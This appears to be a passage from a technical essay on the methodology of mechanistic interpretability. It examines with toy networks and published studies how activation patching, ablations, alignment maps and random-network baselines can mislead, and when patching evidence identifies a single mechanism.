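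To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the verdicts. The team moved these neurons' activations step by step from their values on one statement towards their values on the other, and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the step, and 52 of these counteracted the change in the earlier neurons. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also changed roughly in proportion to the step, and all seven counteracted the change in the earlier neurons.

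But a proportional response does not rule out a backup. In the two-unit network, $u_2$ also rises in proportion as $u_1$ falls from 1 to 0, though it contributes nothing to the ordinary run. Better evidence against a backup is that, in each of the four models, the counterweight the team examined most closely already opposed the right verdict before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and both kinds of compensation may well exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open model, in which researchers removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Heads that normally lower the score of a copied word lowered it less and less, and backup heads contributed more.

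A weak patching result is accurate if the component has a counterweight, because the counterweight cancels most of the component's contribution in every run. If the component has a backup instead, it may have supplied the whole answer in the ordinary run, which the patch would miss.

### Redundant causes and causes that do not pass along a chain

Holding the other components fixed does not always reveal a contribution. Suppose that $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 1 and that

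$$B = \min(1,\ A_1 + A_2)$$

When two active components are each enough to make $B$ equal 1, setting either to 0 leaves $B$ at 1, even if the researcher holds the other fixed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the total and direct effects of each component are 0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on one component at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind.

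One solution is to remove components in groups, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller also recommends switching a component on in runs where it is normally off. Like denoising, this shows that either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is enough by itself.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found a clear case of overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's contributions, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. But Mueller argues that missing even a few causes is a problem in such a large search, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and experiments would then miss those kinds more often.

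Researchers who trace a behaviour back through a network face another problem, because dependence does not always pass along a chain, as in Hall's story of Billy tripping on his way to save the window. According to Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, dependence does pass from $A$ through $B$ to $C$ if every path from $A$ to $C$ runs through $B$ and $A$ can be used to give $B$ any of its values. Mueller thinks that single neurons and heads will rarely meet such conditions, since information can usually get around them by other routes. All the information leaving a layer does pass through the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to, but the residual stream as a whole is too complex to interpret.

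As a result, a researcher who keeps only the components that change the output will miss some that contribute to the inputs of later components. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with 4. They found a feature in its fourth attention layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the answer. He found features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing lists. He also found features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample.

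Mueller considers replacing the counterfactual theory of causation with another. Regularity theories would again count mere correlations as causes. Conserved-quantity theories would need a quantity that a transformer conserves, and it isn't clear what that would be. Mueller therefore keeps the counterfactual approach and advises researchers to read each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects. This advice is sound, and it also means that an unchanged output is weak evidence that a component contributed nothing.

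### A state that no input produces

In the run that revealed the contribution of $u_1$, both units were at 0. This never happens without intervention, because $u_2$ is 1 whenever $u_1$ is 0. It didn't mislead us here because we could see from the equations what each unit was doing, but in other cases an impossible combination can give a false picture of the network.

The network that compares two pairs of inputs gives an example. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the right answer is "false". The first two activations are 1 and 0. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, they are 0 and 1. Suppose a researcher runs the first input but patches in only the second unit's activation from the other run:

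| Run | $h_1, h_2$ | $Y$ | Network's answer | Simple model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | false | false |
| Source: 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | false | false |
| Only $h_2$ patched | 1, 1 | 0.02 | false | true |

In the patched run, $h_1 + h_2$ is 2, so $Y$ is 2 − 1.98, or 0.02. In the simple model, two equal activations mean that the first pair matches. The second pair matches too, so the simple model predicts "true".

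Each activation's value comes from a real run, but no input could give both values at once. The output of 0.02 is also new, because the network gives only 0 or 0.01 on inputs of 0s and 1s.

Geiger and colleagues do not require the translation to cover such states, so for them the patch is not evidence against the simple model. This is reasonable if the simple model is meant to describe how the network handles its inputs. But the patch does refute the claim that the simple model predicts the result of every possible intervention on the four units.

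Removing a component can also take it outside its normal range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. A researcher who wants to erase the difference should set it to 5. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, with +1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −5. It makes the neuron look far more "false" than any false statement does. Their general formula, for a midpoint $m$, a difference $\Delta$ from the original value to the partner's, and a new value $v$, is

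$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Since $\Delta$ is in the denominator, the dose is largest for the pairs of statements that the neuron distinguishes least. Zeroing the neuron for every pair therefore gives each pair a different dose, which the experimenter did not choose.

### How often patches leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is common for patches that copy some neurons' activations and leave others alone. In their simplest case, a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. One natural state is a distance $r$ to the right of the centre and another is a distance $r$ above it. Taking the first neuron's value from one and the second neuron's value from the other gives a state at a distance of

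$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is outside the disc. Someone who tries every combination will leave the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the neurons. In the pair-comparing network, the natural values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 0, 1. These are three corners of a square, and the patch landed on the fourth. The proof does not show that any particular patch leaves the range, or that leaving it does harm.

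Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence produced by three common methods. One adds the average difference between two classes of activations, another replaces activations with a reconstruction built from learned features, and the third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions to patch. For all three, the altered states as a group lay further from the natural states than the natural states did in a baseline comparison with themselves. Grant and colleagues add that Lindsey and colleagues sometimes multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

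### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unnatural state does no harm if it affects later layers in the same way as a natural one. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, changing them from 1 and 0 to 2 and −1 has no effect on that layer. In the toy network that classified reviews, the weight on $A$ was 0, so a researcher could have set $A$ to a million without affecting the label.

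Grant and colleagues stress that whether a patch does harm depends on the claim it is used to support. Changing two activations from 1 and 0 to 2 and −1 leaves their sum the same, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much each activation normally adds.

They also construct a case where the divergence is harmful. A layer with four activations, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, feeds three units, and the network assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive:

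$$k_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$k_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \qquad k_3 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - c - d)$$

| State | $a, b, c, d$ | $k_1, k_2, k_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
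| Class B, second, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The researcher subtracts the average class B state from the average class A state and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state. Both now count as class A. But the first shifted state gets its score entirely from $k_3$, which is 0 in all four natural states, so the result doesn't show that the network normally uses this direction to tell the classes apart.

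An intervention may also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. With a weak signal, the first shifted state is still classified as A. With a signal between 0.75 and 1, the network outputs C, although a signal of that size never causes this in an ordinary run. A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss this effect.

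### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

Methods such as Boundless DAS learn which directions to patch by checking whether the output changes as a simple causal model predicts. They can succeed at this with unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training. For each patch, they collect natural states that have the values the patched state is supposed to have, and average them. If $\hat{h}$ is the patched state and $\bar{h}$ is this average, the penalty is

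$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - \bar{h} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, \bar{h})$$

It is small when the two states are close together and point in the same direction. The training changes only the choice of directions to patch, not the network's weights.

On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, the team trained with a version of the penalty instead of the usual objective. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move to turn it into another, fell from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% with either objective. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes not used to find them.

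Grant and colleagues warn that a patch can be closer to the natural states and still activate an unused pathway. An average of natural states may also be unnatural. In the example with three units, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 for this average, so the network would not assign it to class A.

### The dispute over patching a direction

Some patches change one direction in activation space, which may combine many neurons, and leave the other directions alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature, while really working through a dormant pathway. A small network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1 shows how:

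$$A = 2X, \quad D = 0, \quad E = X, \quad Y = 0 \cdot A + D + E$$

$A$ changes with the input but has no effect on the output. $D$ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every input. Normally, the input affects the output only through $E$.

With $X = 0$ as the base and $X = 1$ as the source, a researcher patches the direction in which $A$ and $D$ rise together. This sets $A + D$ to its source value of 2 and leaves $A - D$ at its base value of 0, so $A$ and $D$ both become 1. $E$ is still 0, yet $Y$ rises from 0 to 1, its value on the source input. By the usual measure, the patch has fully restored the source behaviour, even though neither $A$ nor $D$ helps the network compute $Y$ from $X$ in ordinary runs.

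In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov's team saw in practice to how the team trained and evaluated its patches. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

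The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the titles. Makelov and colleagues do not say that patching directions is always unsuitable, and they look for further evidence that would show when a result is faithful. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, a perfect score in the toy network does not show that the result is faithful, because the patch gets that score without using the normal route. The researcher would have to check whether $D$ ever takes the value 1 on an ordinary input, and whether the output still changes if she patches $A$ without $D$.

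### Limiting interventions to reachable states

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, proposes a way to silence neurons without ever putting the network in a state that no input could produce. The method gradually changes the input until the network itself brings the neurons' activations down to zero, instead of overwriting them. Bleher calls this a coherent counterfactual ablation.

At each step, the method looks for the smallest change to the input that lowers all the chosen neurons at the same rate. If the matrix $J$ records how strongly these neurons respond to each input and $u$ is the wanted change in their activations, it solves

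$$Jv = u$$

for the smallest $v$. When no exact solution exists, it uses the closest approximation. To silence $h_1$ in the pair-comparing network, starting from 1, 0, 0, 0, the method lowers the first input and raises the second by the same amount. It stops at 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, where the first pair matches and $h_1$ is 0.

A change to the input, however, affects other neurons too. In the network for reviews, $A$ and $B$ both depend on the input $X$, but only $B$ influences the label. To lower $A$ from 3 to 0, the method has to lower $X$ from 1 to 0, which also lowers $B$ and changes the label from positive to negative. Setting $A$ to 0 directly had no effect on the label. The reachable intervention therefore restores the correlation between $A$ and the label that the ordinary intervention removed, just as lowering a barometer's needle by lowering the air pressure may well bring a storm.

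Moving the input is therefore not a clean intervention on $A$ by Woodward's conditions, because it affects the label by a route that bypasses $A$. The same problem appears in Bleher's handmade network, which sorts points into four quadrants. Its strongest links run in both directions between the neuron for a quadrant and the two earlier neurons that detect its sides, but a later neuron cannot cause the activity of an earlier one in the same run. The links are better evidence that neurons respond to the same feature, which is how Bleher mainly interprets them. Bleher tested the method only on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of three or four neurons, and randomly initialised networks produced structures about as large as those in trained ones.

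The method would also miss the contribution of $u_1$ in the two-unit network. As the input falls from 1 to 0, $u_2$ rises to compensate for $u_1$, and the output stays at 1. To reveal $u_1$'s contribution, the researcher has to hold $u_2$ at 0 while $u_1$ falls, and no input does both. So if she allows only reachable states, she cannot always measure a direct effect.

In the pair-comparing network, a researcher can avoid both problems by patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, as Geiger and colleagues do. If she takes their values from a run on 0, 0, 0, 0 and patches them into a run on 1, 0, 1, 0, the first layer is in the same state that the input 0, 0, 1, 0 would produce. The patch changes only the layer's information about the first pair. She has no such guarantee in a language model, because its layers mix information from the whole prompt and she seldom knows in advance which neurons belong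 together.

When she cannot avoid unnatural states, she can at least measure how far they are from natural ones. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting this distance, repeating the patch in varied contexts, and checking whether it activates units that are silent in ordinary runs. The last check would have detected $k_3$. She can also patch in small steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did, to see whether the output changes while the patched state is still within the natural range or only when it is far outside it.

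### What a network does and what it can be made to do

Whether a patch is misleading depends on what the researcher wants to know. If she wants to control a model, she may not care whether ordinary inputs ever produce the state she creates. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful even if it works through a dormant pathway, as long as it has no unwanted effects in other contexts. Even when the state is strange, the patch establishes that the answer depends on her intervention.

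Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know the total effect of an intervention, including any compensation by other components. If she removes the name mover heads from GPT-2 small to stop it from giving the right name, the backup heads may supply the name anyway. She has to find these heads too, although they normally don't copy the name.

To find the efficient cause of an answer the model has already given, a researcher has to find out what the components did in that run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuit that compensates when that layer is removed. For a past answer, it is the layer that had the effect in the intact network. A backup that was inactive did not help to produce the answer, just as Billy's rock did not help to break the bottle. For the same reason, a pathway that only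 the patch activated was not a cause of the original answer.

The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku could support either kind of claim. If the model still answers "Sacramento" when the California features are only as active as they are on the Oakland prompt, the swap is evidence about how the model normally gets from a state to its capital. If the answer changes only when the features are much more active than that, the experiment shows that researchers can make the model say "Sacramento", but they need other evidence about how it normally gets to "Austin".

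## Whether patching evidence picks out one mechanism

When Wang and colleagues patched head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell, so the output depended on the head. We can't tell from the patch alone what the head was doing. It might have copied the right name to the output, suppressed the wrong name, or passed on the result of a selection made in an earlier head. Patching the head would reduce the logit difference under any of these mechanisms.

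A question is identifiable if only one answer fits the available evidence, ignoring differences we have declared irrelevant. Answers that we cannot tell apart using the evidence form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. We can tell which is which with a magnet, but not by just looking at them or weighing them.

### Two pathways that each suffice

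*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which the usual test for a circuit gives several answers. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

$$A = X, \quad B = X, \quad Y = \max(A, B)$$

To find the circuit behind the output, a researcher sets every unit outside a candidate circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits containing only $A$, only $B$, and both all pass. The researcher could rule out the circuit containing both by preferring smaller circuits, but could not use size to choose between $A$ and $B$, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

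A researcher can learn more by patching one unit at a time. If the circuit she has proposed is correct, patching a unit outside it should not change the output.

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, $A$ set to 1 | Input 0, $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction from $A$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction from $B$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction from both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

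Only the pair predicts all four results, so a researcher who had preferred the smallest circuit would have rejected the right one. The single-unit patches made the question identifiable. In general, if $Q$ is a set of experiments and $Z(Q)$ is the set of candidates that predict all of them correctly, then

$$Q \subseteq Q' \;\Rightarrow\; Z(Q') \subseteq Z(Q)$$

More experiments can only shrink the equivalence class. In this case, it was obvious which patches to run. But in a language model, two pathways may both be active on some prompts and not on others, and nobody knows in advance which patches will separate them.

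### Patching everything except the circuit

Denoising and noising a circuit can also fail to decide between two candidates. Consider a chain of two units:

$$u = X, \quad v = u, \quad Y = v$$

One researcher proposes that the circuit is $u$ alone, and another proposes $u$ and $v$ together. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. Patching either circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run restores the output to 1, and patching its corrupted activations into the clean run lowers it to 0. Both circuits therefore pass the tests researchers call sufficiency and necessity.

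Researchers can distinguish the two candidates by restoring the units each one leaves out to their clean-run values during the corrupted run. If $u$ is the whole circuit, $v$ is one of the units left out, so they set $v$ to 1 and leave $u$ at 0. The output is 1. Units outside the proposed circuit can therefore restore the behaviour without it, so $u$ alone is incomplete. The larger circuit leaves out nothing that could do this. But a circuit that contained every unit in the network would always pass this test, so the test is useful only alongside some reason to prefer smaller circuits.

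Patching a group of units together also doesn't show how those units are connected to each other. If a researcher overwrites $u$ and $v$ together, the output follows $v$ whether $v$ normally gets its value from $u$ or directly from the input. To find out which, she has to patch $u$ by itself.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test them. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

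The team first looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else in the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The team also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for activations that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted, and the team found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

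The same unit can be read as different logic gates because a gate's output has only two possible values, while an activation can have many. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count every activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. To choose between these readings, we would have to find out whether an activation of 1 affects later units more like a 0 or more like a 2.

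Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

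These figures overstate how many rival mechanisms there are. Circuits $A$ and $B$ in the two-pathway network both pass the removal test, but they are rivals only if someone claims that one is the whole mechanism. Otherwise they are two parts of a redundant network. Méloux and colleagues also count one algorithm matched to two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might well carry out the same step twice. The different readings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they attribute different computations to the same units.

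### When the translation does the computing

Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows how much depends on the translation between a network and an algorithm. Two programs decide whether both pairs of inputs match or neither does. The first is the simple model of three comparisons that they matched with their pair-comparing network:

$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \quad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \quad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

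A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The other program has already worked out the answer at the middle step and only copies it to the output:

$$D_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \quad D_2 = \big[[x_1 = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]\big], \quad C = D_2$$

Suppose a network works like the program with $D_1$ and $D_2$. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, neither pair matches, so $D_1$ is 0 and $D_2$ is 1. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, $D_1$ is 1. If a researcher patches that value into the run on 1, 0, 1, 0, the output stays at 1. Setting $B_1$ to 1 in the other program would have changed the output to 0, so the researcher can tell the two programs apart with an ordinary patch.

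It no longer does so if she may translate the activations first. She can use

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

Each pair of values for $D_1$ and $D_2$ corresponds to exactly one pair for $B_1$ and $B_2$, so the translation loses no information. She translates $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$ into $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$, changes $B_1$ to 1, and translates the result back into $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$. The network now outputs 0, as the program with $B_1$ and $B_2$ predicts. The same procedure gives the predicted output for every such patch, but only because the translation makes a comparison that the network's last step does not make.

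Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable translation, which they call an alignment map, exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends, as with all finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has states that would lead to each possible output.
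4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the network's input from a layer's state. The map can then compute the algorithm's output after the patch, and the third assumption guarantees that some state makes the network produce that output. With no limits on the map, even 100% interchange-intervention accuracy therefore cannot show which algorithm the network uses.

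### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on such networks. They used reversible neural networks as maps and trained them so that patching would produce the outputs an algorithm predicts. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. With linear maps, the comparisons of pairs in trained networks had seemed much easier to find in the early layers than in the third. This difference disappeared with flexible maps, so the choice of map also affected where the algorithm's variables seemed to be.

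The team then turned to sentences like the one about Mary and John, using four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear and so determines which name comes next. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet flexible maps could match the algorithm to all four models, and did so perfectly before the models were trained.

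The maps seem to have learned the task themselves. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names missing from their training data. A map can also exist even if training can't find it. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every map for one algorithm for comparing pairs, which stores the first object and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible maps lacked the capacity for it.

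### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some places passed by chance because the analysis tested so many without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check on interpretability methods. The researcher applies her method to copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If $R$ is the number of random copies and $k$ of them do at least as well, then

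$$p = \frac{1 + k}{R + 1}$$

A small $p$ means random networks rarely match the trained network's score. With 20 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on probes. Probes for positive and negative film reviews did better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they weren't reliably better than probes on 100 random copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were reliably better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the representations of single words and survives a pass through random layers.

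The same check would have cast doubt on the perfect matches with untrained Pythia models. However, the paper overstates the work of Sutter and colleagues when it says they proved that causal abstraction methods can explain random networks. Their theorem assumes a network that solves the task, and their evidence on random networks comes from experiments.

A method that passes this check has found something that training put into the network, but several explanations of it may remain. In the network with two pathways, random copies would rarely compute the right output, but comparing them with the original would not help us choose between $A$ and $B$.

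### Narrowing the class

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, under which a variable corresponds to directions in activation space. This would settle the case of the two programs, because no weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ can show whether they are equal. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model became more successful at the task, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But the team could not give a principled reason for trusting linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model.

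Allowing only linear maps may also exclude real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues report that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that no linear map can recover. They knew of no such case in a large language model. A researcher who uses only linear maps therefore assumes that the network stores information in a way those maps can recover, and her result depends on that assumption.

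Geiger and colleagues would not restrict the maps in the definition of implementation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map fits, because anyone with the map could use it to control the network. They deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two results agree. If she uses the program with $B_1$ and $B_2$, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell whether two arrows match.

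The maps that failed on new names do not meet this demand. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which linear maps helped predict how language models handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. But prediction cannot distinguish every pair of candidates. A child who used the program with $D_1$ and $D_2$ could give the same answers about arrows.

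Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. A patching experiment can identify the average change in output when certain activations take certain values on certain prompts. Researchers who call those activations "the mechanism" are also claiming that the behaviour needs them and that no other components could produce it. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different uses require different degrees of identification. Steering a model may require finding only the right group of directions, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge may require knowing what each direction does.

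Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without saying what that way is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, each should win about half the time. With two comparisons in each of $n$ rounds, and $s$ wins for the model's own variant, the score is

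$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The score is 1 if the variant wins exactly half the comparisons and 0 if it wins all of them.

They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs, though all the networks were at least 96% accurate. On the sentences about two people, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

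The method could save a lot of work, since a researcher who understood a small model might not need to study a larger one with the same mechanism. But it does not identify the shared mechanism. Sun and Toneva also had to know which components lie outside the circuit to make the variants, so any doubt about the circuit is also a reason to doubt the score.

### Explanations to discover or tools to use

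Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network already contains an explanation of its behaviour. They point out that a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned some of the structure in its training data. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions, and they think networks learn regularities of this kind. They call the ideal account of this learned structure the network's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

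This is a reasonable account of what researchers hope to find. But a step in an explanation can match an activation only under some translation between them. If any translation is allowed, the program with $B_1$ and $B_2$ matches a network that works like the other program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also need to restrict which translations are allowed. Even if each network has just one true explanation, finding it requires evidence that rules out the others.

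*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more pragmatic view, on which explanations are simplified models that answer questions people have chosen to ask. Researchers choose the questions according to their purposes. But once they have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and a measure of error, which explanations do best is a fact about the network.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues made a stronger pragmatic proposal, that researchers choose practical tasks as proxies for their ultimate goal and judge progress by their results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the goal, and they mention probes that failed when the kind of text changed. They argue that to know when success will carry over, researchers must rule out explanations that work on the proxy but fail elsewhere.

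They are right that success has to carry over, but this doesn't require a single explanation. If all the explanations remaining in the class make the same prediction about the cases that matter, a researcher can rely on it without knowing which one is true. In the network with $A$ and $B$, a researcher needs to know about both pathways to switch them both off, but can use either explanation to predict the output on ordinary inputs.

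### Why this is not Hume's problem

Al-Ghazali's argument about fire and cotton also concerns two explanations that fit the same observations, but no patch can separate them. A believer in production and an occasionalist expect the same result from every patch, so both views belong to $Z(Q)$ for every possible set of experiments $Q$. The circuits $A$ and $B$, by contrast, predicted different results for some patches, and running those patches ruled out each circuit as the whole mechanism.

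Some descriptions of a network may also make the same predictions about every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. A researcher can treat such a difference as irrelevant, as she does when she describes a layer in terms of neurons or directions, without losing anything that would help her predict or control the network. Someone who believes that causes produce their effects can't treat the difference between production and mere succession this way, because it is what she wants to know about.

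Assumptions also help more in identifying mechanisms than in establishing causal production. A researcher who assumes that a model stores its variables along directions can find that her results fail on new names or prompts and give up the assumption. But no patching result could count against the assumption that activations have the power to produce outputs.

Solving Hume's problem would not be enough to identify a mechanism. Someone who could perceive the causal power in every transistor would know that each state of the chip had to follow from the one before. But she would still have to find out whether a unit whose activation can be 0, 1 or 2 works as an AND gate or an OR gate.
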